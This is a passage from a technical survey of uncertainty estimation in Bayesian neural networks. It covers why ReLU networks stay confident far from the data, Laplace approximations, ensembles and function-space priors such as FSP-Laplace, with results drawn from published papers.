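For large $d$ the 1 under the root becomes negligible and $d$ cancels, so the confidence approaches a limit. With a positive slope, this limit is above one half but below 1. For $m'=2$ it is 0.96 when $v'=1$ and 0.69 when $v'=16$.

The exact average, without the probit approximation, tends to $\Phi(m'/\sqrt{v'})$, which is 0.977 and 0.691 in these two cases. This limit is the posterior probability that the slope is positive, because far enough from the data every draw of the weights gives a nearly certain prediction.

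Confidence can approach a limit below 1 without falling. In the table below, the logit is always $2d$ and only the variance differs.

| $d$ | MAP | $v = d^2$ | $v = 16d^2$ | $v = 0.1 + 16(d-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With $v=d^2$ or $v=16d^2$, confidence rises with distance. This always happens in a network without bias terms (the constants added at each layer), where confidence along a ray is highest in the far-away limit. If that limit is low, confidence is even lower at any training point on the same ray. The last column shows the behaviour people hope for, in a case where the logit has an uncertain constant as well as an uncertain slope and the training data sit at $d=1$. Fitting the data makes the errors in the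 constant and the slope cancel at $d=1$, so the variance is small there and grows further out.

### How strong the guarantee is

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, turned this argument into a theorem. It covers two-class ReLU networks with at least as many weights as input dimensions, and it uses both the linearisation and the probit approximation. For any Gaussian over the weights with covariance $\Sigma$, the far-away confidence is at most

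$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{s_{\min}(J_u)\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the slope of the logit with respect to the input in the outermost region, $J_u$ holds the derivatives of $u$ with respect to the weights, $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue. The Gaussian does not have to be a posterior. A companion theorem shows that uncertainty in the last layer alone is enough, with the bound

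$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

where $w$ is the vector of last-layer weights.

These bounds can be extremely loose, because $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction that the data constrain best. If $w$ has length 2 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01, the last-layer bound is only about $10^{-14}$ below 1. So the theorem rules out a confidence of exactly 1 in the limit, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence.

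Kristiadi and colleagues fed ten-class networks noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. On the MNIST network, last-layer Laplace reduced mean confidence only from 100.0% to 99.9%, while a Kronecker-factored version over all layers reduced it to 55.6%. On the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer version gave lower mean confidence (17.4%) than the all-layer version (61.8%).

A further proposition in the same paper describes the effect of the prior. Keep the trained weights fixed, use a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight, and assume that the loss curvature $H$ (without the prior) has no negative eigenvalues. Then, with two classes and the probit approximation, the confidence at any input can only stay the same or fall as the prior variance $1/\alpha$ rises. At zero prior variance it equals the MAP confidence. As the prior variance goes to infinity, it ends up no higher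 than

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\pi\lVert J\rVert^2/(8\lambda_{\max}(H))}}\right)$$

(The printed proposition has $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ where its proof gives the inverse. The formula above follows the proof.) The actual limit can be much lower. If the Jacobian at an input has any component along a direction with zero curvature, the logit variance grows without bound and the confidence tends to one half.

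The proposition applies to inputs near the training data as well as distant ones. Kristiadi and colleagues note that a very large prior variance would also lower confidence on the training data and nearby test data, making those predictions under-confident. This happened in their two-class experiments. They used the two classes from each dataset that were hardest for the network to tell apart, and noise images multiplied by 100 as distant inputs. They chose the prior variance partly to raise entropy on noise.

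| Source of the two classes | Test images, MAP | Test images, last-layer Laplace | Noise, MAP | Noise, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

Confidence on noise was close to the ideal of 50% in three of the four cases. But mean confidence on ordinary test images also fell by 19 to 28 percentage points, although the method does not change the predicted classes in the two-class case. Even simple classifiers tell two MNIST digits apart well over 90% of the time, so a mean confidence of 79.4% is far too low.

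### Ensembles far from the data

Averaging several networks doesn't remove this overconfidence. Far from the data, each member's confidence tends to 1, so the ensemble's probability for a class approaches the share of members that predict it. With five members and two classes, the ensemble's confidence ends up at 1, 0.8 or 0.6, and it is 1 whenever the members agree. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a more general result for inputs in which a single feature grows without limit. Under mild conditions on the slopes, ensembles and variational methods settle at a fixed level of uncertainty, whether measured by confidence, entropy or mutual information. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. I think that conclusion is a bit strong only where the fixed level of uncertainty is high, because a classifier that settled at a confidence of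 0.55 everywhere far from the data would still be useful.

*Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) fits a last-layer Laplace approximation to every member of an ensemble and extends the far-away analysis to more than two classes. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on pictures of house numbers, mean confidence was 77.5% for the MAP network, 62.8% for the ensemble, 60.5% for last-layer Laplace and 52.3% for the mixture. Lower confidence did not always mean better detection. The ensemble's confidence was higher on a random valid image than on a random house number about 95.4% of the time, compared with 93.6% for last-layer Laplace, which also lowered confidence on the valid images more than the ensemble did.

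### Bringing the limit down to one half

The limit stays above one half because the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to $d$. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute this to the finite number of ReLU units. Beyond the last region boundary, no more units switch on, so no new source of uncertainty appears.

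Their remedy adds infinitely many ReLU features, with kinks spread evenly along each input axis and random weights that average zero. In one dimension, a feature with its kink at $c$ contributes $(x-c)^2$ to the variance once $x$ has passed $c$. Adding up all the features between 0 and $x$ gives

$$\sigma_0^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\sigma_0^2x^3}{3}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ sets the size of the random weights. The standard deviation now grows like $d^{1.5}$ and outruns the logit. With linearisation and the extended probit, the confidence therefore tends to $1/C$ for any number of classes. The approach can be slow. For a logit of $2d$ with $v=d^2+d^3/3$, the confidence is 0.82 at $d=10$, 0.63 at $d=100$ and 0.54 at $d=1000$.

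The extra features require no training. They form a Gaussian process with mean zero and a variance that is tiny near the origin, so after centring and scaling the data, one can add this variance to that of the logits in an existing Laplace approximation. But the variance is also tiny for unfamiliar images, because their pixel values lie in the same range as those of the training images. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore apply the same construction to the outputs of the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the origin.

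When used to detect unfamiliar images, last-layer Laplace had a false-positive rate of 24.8% on MNIST at a 95% true-positive rate, and the extension cut it to 3.9%. On CIFAR-10, tuning the extra variance on validation data alone reduced the rate only from 29.8% to 29.6%. Adding noise images to the tuning reduced it to 24.2% but slightly raised the expected calibration error (ECE), and tuning on images closer to the training data raised the ECE further. The extension has one multiplier per layer, so it cannot raise the variance on outliers without also raising it on nearby training points.

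### The gap between two clusters

Unfamiliar inputs can also lie between groups of training data. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this case in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using one-dimensional regression. They fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units to two separate clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. The ReLU theorems do not cover this network because tanh units level off for large inputs. A good method should give narrow error bars at the clusters and wide ones between them.

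Linearised Laplace passed, and so did Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as a reference. Mean-field variational inference failed. It fits an independent Gaussian to each weight by optimisation, and its error bars were about as narrow in the gap as at the data. Foong and colleagues prove why for a simpler case, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights $W_i$:

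$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[W_i]\,\text{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}[b]$$

Each hidden unit's input $a_i(x)$ is linear in $x$, so every term in the variance is convex in $x$. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it cannot exceed 0.01 anywhere between them. The same formula applies to a diagonal Laplace approximation over the output weights, so the version that passes is the one with full covariance.

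They then built a harder test from nine public regression datasets. For each input feature, they sorted the examples by that feature, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. Linearised Laplace and mean-field inference performed about equally well on seven of the datasets, but differed greatly on the other two, Energy and Naval. The table gives the NLL for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units (NLL can be negative because the targets are continuous).

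| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap | Naval, random split | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.12 | 104.53 | −5.48 | 260.25 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.82 | 100.16 | −5.79 | 385.33 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.82 | 6.49 | −6.40 | 15.66 |
| Sampled Laplace | 2.77 | 14.08 | −3.19 | −2.20 |

Linearised Laplace avoided the worst failures, but its score of 15.66 was still poor compared with −6.40 on the random split. Sampled Laplace did best in the Naval gap but worst on both random splits, so a gap test should also include ordinary test points.

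The Laplace results use tanh rather than ReLU units because the derivative of a ReLU jumps at its kink, which made the error bars of linearised Laplace jump too.

### Scoring points inside the classes

For classification, the usual toy test is a map of confidence over two-dimensional data. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, drew such maps for the banana data, a two-class problem, using a network with two hidden layers of 16 tanh units. They compared linearised Laplace with their own method, Riemannian Laplace, which draws weights from the same Gaussian but bends the path from the MAP estimate so that it follows regions of low loss. With a prior precision tuned by marginal likelihood, both methods were confident within the data and uncertain outside. They also scored held-out points:

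| Method | Prior precision | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | – | 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.059 |
| Sampled Laplace | Untuned | 0.489 | 0.700 | 0.071 |
| Sampled Laplace | Tuned | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.121 |
| Linearised Laplace | Untuned | 0.869 | 0.403 | 0.130 |
| Linearised Laplace | Tuned | 0.870 | 0.325 | 0.066 |
| Riemannian Laplace | Untuned | 0.871 | 0.285 | 0.028 |
| Riemannian Laplace | Tuned | 0.876 | 0.287 | 0.026 |

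Without tuning, linearised Laplace had more than twice the ECE of the MAP network at the same accuracy. Since the averaging can only lower two-class confidence, the extra error must come mostly from under-confidence. Tuning removed most of the extra error, but the ECE was still no better than the MAP network's. Tuning hardly affected Riemannian Laplace. Untuned sampled Laplace had a lower ECE than untuned linearised Laplace only because its predictions were random and had low confidence.

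A map in the same paper shows this fault on the pinwheel data, which has five classes and 350 training points. Linearised Laplace gave uncertain predictions even for inputs inside the classes.

A confidence map clearly shows when a network is certain everywhere, but it shows under-confidence much less clearly, because most of its area lies outside the data and few readers can tell 0.85 from 0.95 by shade. The two-moons pictures in papers on function-space priors have the same problem. An easy remedy is to draw fresh points from the same clusters as the training data and report the confidence gap and NLL on them for the MAP network and every method on the map.

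*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) compares methods, including an ensemble, on seven two-dimensional, two-class toy problems for which the true label probabilities are known. It scores predictions at test points by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, scaled so that a uniform guess scores 1.

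| Method | Scaled divergence (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.391 ± 0.171 | 0.916 |
| Ensemble | 0.381 ± 0.163 | 0.916 |
| Last-layer Laplace, prior tuned after training | 0.643 ± 0.064 | 0.915 |
| All-layer Laplace, prior tuned during training | 0.567 ± 0.064 | 0.916 |

Both Laplace versions were further from the truth than the plain network, though their accuracy was almost identical. Results varied widely across problems, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little. Their direction is consistent with under-confidence, at least for the last-layer version, which starts from an ordinary trained network. The ensemble barely differed from a single network. But in small regression tasks with up to 200 training points, the same group found that a single network with Laplace could beat an ensemble of five.

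### When a decision depends on the spread

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best value of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate, such as the yield of a chemical process. It fits a model to the points already evaluated and uses the model's mean and standard deviation to choose the next one. The search stops exploring if the standard deviation is too small and wastes evaluations if it is too large.

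Kristiadi and colleagues compared linearised Laplace with a standard Gaussian process, starting each search from 20 random points. Laplace was competitive or better on two standard two-dimensional test functions. In a third task, the search had to find a target handwritten digit among all possible 784-pixel images, given only each guess's distance from the target. Laplace got close within a few iterations, while the Gaussian process did no better than random search. Kristiadi and colleagues credit this result mainly to the network's more accurate mean predictions, so it is weak evidence that the variance estimates are good. Laplace took longer to propose each point, but the exact Gaussian process could run out of memory after about 800 iterations.

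All three searches took place within fixed bounds. On an unbounded space, linearised Laplace with ReLU units can go badly wrong. A common rule for maximisation picks the input with the largest value of

$$a(x) = m(x) + \beta s(x)$$

where $m$ is the predicted mean, $s$ its standard deviation and $\beta$ a weight on exploration. Far from the data both $m$ and $s$ are straight lines in $d$. Suppose the mean falls by 1 per unit of distance and the standard deviation rises by 0.5. With $\beta=3$, the score still rises by 0.5 per unit, so the rule proposes a point infinitely far away in a direction where the network predicts ever worse results. In classification the growing variance offsets the growing logit because the probit formula divides one by the other. This rule adds them, so the offset is gone. The infinite-feature extension would make matters worse, since its standard deviation grows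 faster than any straight line. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel does not have this problem because its mean and variance both level off.

Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting bounds on the search and spreading the initial points evenly within them, which helps to some degree. They also suggest using activation functions that behave better far from the data, or a selection rule that keeps the search close to points already evaluated, though such a rule reduces exploration.

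## Training a network under a prior on functions

A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior far from the data. Several methods train a neural network under the same kind of prior so that the network is accurate near the data and uncertain elsewhere.

### What a weight prior implies about the outputs

A Gaussian prior on the weights usually has one setting, the prior precision $\alpha$, and its effect on the outputs depends on the architecture. A prior that looks vague about the weights can strongly favour confident predictions. For example, in a two-class ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer of 50 units, no bias terms and $\alpha = 1$, each hidden unit adds 0.5 to the prior variance of the logit at $x = 1$. The total variance is 25, so the standard deviation is 5. Adding another hidden layer of 50 units under the same prior raises the standard deviation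 to 25. A logit beyond ±3 gives a confidence above 0.95, so before any training, about 55% of the one-layer networks drawn from this prior are that confident at $x = 1$, and about 90% of the two-layer ones.

The usual remedy is to divide the variance of each weight by the width of its layer. As *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) explains, the network's prior then approaches a Gaussian process as the layers get wider. This controls the scale, but the kernel of that process comes from the activation function, not from knowledge of the task.

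*Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with 20 noisy points from $y = x^3$. Networks of different sizes gave drastically different predictions under a weight prior, but the larger networks all gave similar predictions under a prior on functions.

### Writing the prior as a kernel

A Gaussian process prior has interpretable settings. The mean function is the prediction before any data, and multiplying the kernel by $s^2$ gives each output a prior standard deviation of $s$. The kernel's form sets how smooth the functions are and whether they repeat, while the length scale sets how quickly they vary. The table gives the correlation between the function's values at two inputs for three common kernels with a length scale of 1.

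| Kernel | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 3 | Typical function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.995 | 0.882 | 0.607 | 0.011 | Very smooth |
| Matérn-1/2 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.050 | Continuous but jagged |
| Periodic, period 1 | 0.826 | 0.135 | 1 | 1 | Repeats exactly |

The sum of two kernels is also a kernel, so someone who knows that a quantity has a slow trend and a yearly cycle can encode both in the prior by adding a smooth kernel to a periodic one, which they could not do by choosing a value of $\alpha$.

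If the prior has mean zero and its kernel decays with distance, predictions far from the data have maximum entropy. The posterior mean at $x$ is a weighted sum of the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. These values go to zero as $x$ moves away from the data, so the mean goes to zero and the variance returns to its prior value $s^2$. If each class has the same independent prior, the logits there are independent draws from one Gaussian. No class is favoured, so every averaged probability is $1/C$ and the entropy is $\ln C$, whatever the value of $s$.

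Suppose the data fix a two-class logit at 3 at one input, with $s = 3$ and a squared-exponential kernel. By the probit approximation, the confidence is 0.95 at that input, 0.73 one length scale away, 0.55 at two and 0.50 at three. If the length scale is short, confidence also falls this way on valid inputs. The mean logit decays to zero here, whereas under linearised Laplace the logit of a ReLU network keeps growing and the variance has to offset that growth. A periodic kernel avoids this decay because its correlations never die out.

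A network's logits won't go to zero on their own, though. The training procedure has to push them there.

### Why the usual divergence is infinite

Variational inference is a natural way to train under such a prior. It chooses a distribution $q$ from a convenient family by maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence penalises distance from the prior $p$. When $q$ and $p$ are distributions over weights, this is routine. For distributions over functions, Sun and colleagues proved that the divergence is the largest value, or more exactly the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs:

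$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sup_{X}\ \text{KL}\big(q(f(X)) \,\|\, p(f(X))\big)$$

With a Gaussian process prior, this supremum is usually infinite. A model with a single weight shows why. Let $f(x) = w$ with $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$, so the function has the same value at every input. Take a prior under which the values at two distant inputs are independent, each with variance 1. For Gaussians with mean zero at $n$ inputs, where the model has covariance $\Sigma$ and the prior has covariance $K$, the divergence is

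$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{tr}(K^{-1}\Sigma) - n + \ln\frac{\det K}{\det \Sigma}\right]$$

At the two inputs, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1, so its determinant is zero and the divergence is infinite. The model always makes the two values equal, which has probability zero under the prior.

A linearised network with $P$ weights has the same problem at $P+1$ inputs, because its functions vary in at most $P$ independent ways. Training typically uses a few hundred inputs and a network with far more weights than that, so the computed divergence can be finite even though the quantity it estimates is not. Cinquin and Bamler (2024) prove this for linearised networks and Gaussian process priors in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, and they attribute numerical instability in earlier methods to the mismatch.

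The divergence is finite when the prior and $q$ both come from Gaussians over the weights of the same architecture. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt et al., 2020) explains that the divergence between the functions is then at most the divergence between the weights. If the architectures differ, the divergence is not guaranteed to be finite.

### Variational methods and their workarounds

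Sun and colleagues noted that the divergence may be infinite. Their method, functional variational inference, compares the network with the prior at a fixed number of inputs, which they call measurement points and later papers call context points. According to Cinquin and Bamler, it also adds white noise to stop the divergence from growing without bound as the number of points increases. An ordinary network has no formula for the density of its outputs, so the method estimates the gradient of the divergence from random draws.

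Sun and colleagues first searched for the points where the network differed most from the prior, to approximate the supremum. This generalised badly because those points tended to lie near the training data, where the data had moved the network furthest from the prior, and nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere. They then switched to a mix of training inputs and random points from the region where they wanted predictions. If the points include every training input, the objective is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

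Rudner, Chen and colleagues, in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), keep the divergence finite by using a prior that comes from Gaussian weights in the same network. They linearise the network under both the prior and the approximate posterior, which makes the outputs Gaussian and gives the divergence a formula. At each training step, they estimate the supremum by drawing several sets of context points and taking the largest divergence, an estimate they call crude. Because the prior still comes from weights, users can choose one that is uncertain at the context points, but they can't specify a period or a length scale.

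Cinquin and Bamler keep the Gaussian process and change the divergence. Their method, generalised function-space variational inference, also linearises the network and adds a small number to the diagonal of both covariance matrices. In the one-weight example, adding 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.88, adding 0.01 gives 1.96, and adding $10^{-10}$ gives 11.2. The divergence tends to infinity as the added number goes to zero, but only logarithmically. With $M$ context points, the added number is $\gamma M$, and for a fixed $\gamma$ the error of the estimate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$. A larger $\gamma$ weakens the prior. Cinquin and Bamler set $\gamma$ to $10^{-10}$ in nearly all their experiments.

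Function-space empirical Bayes, from Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, has no divergence between distributions over functions at all. It trains what is in effect a single network and adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{C} f_k(\hat{x})^\top K^{-1} f_k(\hat{x}) + \frac{\tau_\theta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $f_k(\hat{x})$ holds the logits of class $k$ at the context points, $\theta$ is the vector of weights, and $\tau_f$ and $\tau_\theta$ set the strength of the two parts. The matrix $K$ comes from the features of a fixed network, either pretrained or randomly initialised. The penalty is smallest when the logits at the context points are all zero, which makes the classes equally probable. The method therefore produces high entropy without variance over the weights. When a network pretrained on ImageNet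 was trained on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 1.3% with this method and 3.2% with ordinary MAP training, at the same accuracy of 96.2%.

### FSP-Laplace step by step

*FSP-LAPLACE* (Cinquin, Pförtner et al., 2024) combines a Gaussian process prior with linearised Laplace. It uses the prior during training as well as afterwards, unlike methods that leave a trained network unchanged.

**The loss.** For function values at a finite set of inputs $C$, a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $K$ has negative log density $\frac{1}{2}f(C)^\top K^{-1} f(C)$ plus a constant. A space of functions has no density, but this expression has a counterpart there, half the squared norm of the function under the kernel $k$. The squared norm is the supremum of $f(C)^\top K^{-1} f(C)$ over all finite sets $C$. With prior mean $\mu$, the training loss becomes

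$$R(w) = -\sum_n \ln p(y_n \mid f(x_n, w)) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert f(\cdot, w) - \mu\rVert_k^2$$

The norm replaces the penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ used in ordinary training. It penalises large values and abrupt changes. With a squared-exponential kernel and $s = 1$, the penalty is about 4.5 if the logits are 3 at both of two inputs 0.1 length scales apart, and about 1,800 if they are 3 and −3. If the inputs are three length scales apart, the penalty for logits of 3 and −3 is only about 9.

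Without a density, a MAP estimate can't be defined in the usual way, as the density's peak. Cinquin and colleagues instead use a weak mode, which is roughly a function for which a tiny ball around it holds at least as much probability as a ball of the same size around any other function. Minimising the loss over all functions with finite norm gives a weak mode. When the search is restricted to functions the network can represent, they prove a limiting result and leave the last step as a conjecture.

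The network's function also needs a finite norm. For the Matérn family of kernels, this means the function must be smooth enough, so a ReLU network, which has kinks, does not qualify under the smoother kernels in the family. Cinquin and Bamler saw a related problem with their own method. Small ReLU networks underfitted with a smooth prior, and their uncertainty collapsed with a rough one, whereas small tanh networks worked with most standard kernels.

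**The penalty at context points.** The norm of a neural network generally has no formula, so FSP-Laplace estimates the squared norm as $(f(C)-\mu(C))^\top K^{-1}(f(C)-\mu(C))$ at a small set of context points $C$, and draws a new set at every training step. The true squared norm is the supremum of this expression over all finite sets of points, so the estimate is never too high and is usually too low. For example, the function $3k(x,0)$ is a bump of height 3 with a squared norm of 9. A single context point at the centre of the bump gives exactly 9, but one placed a length scale away gives 3.3. A function that equals the prior mean at every context point would incur no penalty on that step.

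A method from *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) could show how much the penalty misses for a given trained function. It estimates the RKHS norm on finer and finer sets of points, fits a curve to the estimates and extrapolates to a spacing of zero. A variant estimates an upper bound on the norm.

**The linearised posterior.** After training, FSP-Laplace linearises the network around its weights $w^*$ and computes the curvature of the loss:

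$$\Lambda = J(C)^\top K^{-1} J(C) + G$$

The matrix $G$ is the same GGN as in ordinary linearised Laplace, but the first term replaces $\alpha I$. For a weight change $u$, the first term gives the estimated squared norm of the resulting change in the function. Weight changes that alter the outputs a lot or make them jagged therefore have low prior probability, while the prior does not penalise changes that leave the function the same. The inverse of $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the weights, from which the logit variance is computed as before.

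This step needs many more context points than a training step, because they now define the prior permanently. Cinquin and colleagues used 25,000 in their image experiments. Their method never stores the full matrices. The iterative Lanczos method finds a low-rank approximation to $K^{-1}$, the network's derivatives map it to weight space, and the remaining computation uses only the few directions it spans.

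Moving the weights in some directions barely changes the function at any context point or training input. These directions should have zero eigenvalues in $\Lambda$ and be left out, but rounding errors make the eigenvalues tiny positive numbers, whose inverses are enormous variances. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, data can never raise the variance above its prior value. FSP-Laplace therefore removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, one at a time, until the posterior variance at every context point is no larger than the prior variance.

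For example, suppose three directions have eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.001, the logit at a context point has a derivative of 1 along each, and the prior variance there is 4. The total variance is $0.01 + 1 + 1{,}000$, far above the limit of 4. Removing the direction with eigenvalue 0.001 reduces it to 1.01. The removed direction then contributes no variance, whereas ordinary linearised Laplace would give an unconstrained direction its full prior variance of $1/\alpha$. The rule can therefore understate uncertainty. It also checks only the context points, so the variance could exceed the prior variance elsewhere.

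### Results where the prior encodes real knowledge

On the two-moons data, a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, the MAP network and linearised Laplace stayed confident well outside the data. FSP-Laplace returned to equal class probabilities there, and its variance grew. Its decision boundary was smooth with a squared-exponential kernel and rough with a Matérn-1/2 kernel. Three or five context points were enough to give useful uncertainty, though rough priors needed more. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Cinquin and colleagues tuned the kernel by marginal likelihood but fixed the weight prior of linearised Laplace at a standard deviation of 1. They also showed only maps for this problem, so the results don't measure confidence on valid points.

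Two scientific tasks tested the methods with real prior knowledge. The first task was to predict the monthly concentration of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, training on the first 70% of the record from 1974 to 2024 and testing on the rest. The kernel was a combination already known to fit this series well, and all the networks also received a sine and cosine of the time of year as inputs. The second task was to estimate ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements, with 544 used for testing. For this task, the kernel and the networks both split the flow into a part without rotation and a part without sources or sinks.

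| Method | Mauna Loa, squared error | Mauna Loa, log-likelihood | Ocean, squared error | Ocean, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.90 | −6,015 | 0.0169 | 0.28 |
| Functional variational inference | 38.38 | −13,595 | 0.0184 | −35.3 |
| Linearised Laplace | 28.26 | −16,140 | 0.0320 | −126,845 |
| Gaussian process | 35.66 | −2,124 | 0.0131 | −0.51 |

On Mauna Loa, FSP-Laplace had about a quarter of the Gaussian process's squared error but a much worse log-likelihood, which Cinquin and colleagues attribute to all the networks underestimating the noise in the data. On the ocean task, FSP-Laplace had the best log-likelihood, while the plain Gaussian process made the most accurate predictions. Cinquin and Bamler found that the Gaussian process was also more accurate than their own method, and suggest that the kernel describes the flow so well that adding a network only makes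 predictions worse. Linearised Laplace scored very poorly on the ocean task, but its weight prior was again fixed, so tuning might have improved the score.

The advantage is smaller without such knowledge. On 11 tabular regression datasets, the plain MAP network had the best mean rank for log-likelihood (1.36), ahead of FSP-Laplace and functional variational inference (both 1.64) and linearised Laplace (2.73). Linearised Laplace (1.73) did slightly better than FSP-Laplace (1.82) at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

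### Results on images

For images, Cinquin and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. As context points, they compared images with uniformly random pixels against images from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same greyscale format. To measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, they used each training dataset as the unfamiliar data for networks trained on the other, and fitted a single entropy threshold to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Fitting the threshold requires labelled examples of both, which a deployed system may not have.

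MNIST:

| Method | Context points | ECE | Log-likelihood | Accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | KMNIST | 0.002 | −0.043 | 0.989 | 0.977 |
| FSP-Laplace | Random | 0.002 | −0.037 | 0.989 | 0.895 |
| Functional variational inference | KMNIST | 0.073 | −0.238 | 0.943 | 0.891 |
| Functional variational inference | Random | 0.064 | −0.145 | 0.976 | 0.894 |
| Linearised Laplace | – | 0.013 | −0.043 | 0.989 | 0.907 |
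| MAP | – | 0.003 | −0.039 | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | – | 0.035 | −0.301 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

Fashion-MNIST:

| Method | Context points | ECE | Log-likelihood | Accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | KMNIST | 0.018 | −0.255 | 0.909 | 0.994 |
| FSP-Laplace | Random | 0.020 | −0.259 | 0.909 | 0.797 |
| Functional variational inference | KMNIST | 0.024 | −0.311 | 0.906 | 0.975 |
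| Functional variational inference | Random | 0.027 | −0.300 | 0.910 | 0.925 |
| Linearised Laplace | – | 0.014 | −0.290 | 0.897 | 0.801 |
| MAP | – | 0.016 | −0.281 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | – | 0.027 | −0.479 | 0.848 | 0.938 |

FSP-Laplace and the MAP network were both well calibrated on valid images. Their ECEs differed by only 0.001 on MNIST, and the MAP network's was slightly lower on Fashion-MNIST. The function-space prior therefore had little effect on calibration on these two datasets.

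Functional variational inference did worse on MNIST. With random context points, its error rate was 0.024 and its ECE was 0.064. Over-confidence can contribute no more to the ECE than the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1, so at least 0.040 of the ECE must come from under-confidence.

Cinquin and Bamler ran almost the same experiment with their regularised divergence and with the tractable method of Rudner and colleagues:

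| Method | Context points | MNIST ECE | MNIST OOD accuracy | Fashion-MNIST ECE | Fashion-MNIST OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised divergence | KMNIST | 0.006 | 0.980 | 0.042 | 0.997 |
| Regularised divergence | Random | 0.002 | 0.921 | 0.020 | 0.853 |
| Tractable method | KMNIST | 0.006 | 0.893 | 0.021 | 0.779 |
| Tractable method | Random | 0.007 | 0.887 | 0.022 | 0.802 |

Their linearised Laplace baseline had an ECE of 0.048 on MNIST, compared with 0.013 for the one in the FSP-Laplace paper. The likely reason for the difference is that their baseline used a diagonal approximation to the covariance, while the FSP-Laplace paper used a Kronecker-factored one. By the same argument as above, at least 0.032 of the 0.048 must come from under-confidence.

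### Prior knowledge or a hint about the test

On images, nearly all of FSP-Laplace's advantage in detecting unfamiliar inputs came from the KMNIST context points. Its OOD accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 0.994 with KMNIST context points and 0.797 with random ones, practically the same as the MAP network's 0.794. Random pixels look nothing like a handwritten digit, so a network can learn to be uncertain about noise while staying confident about digits.

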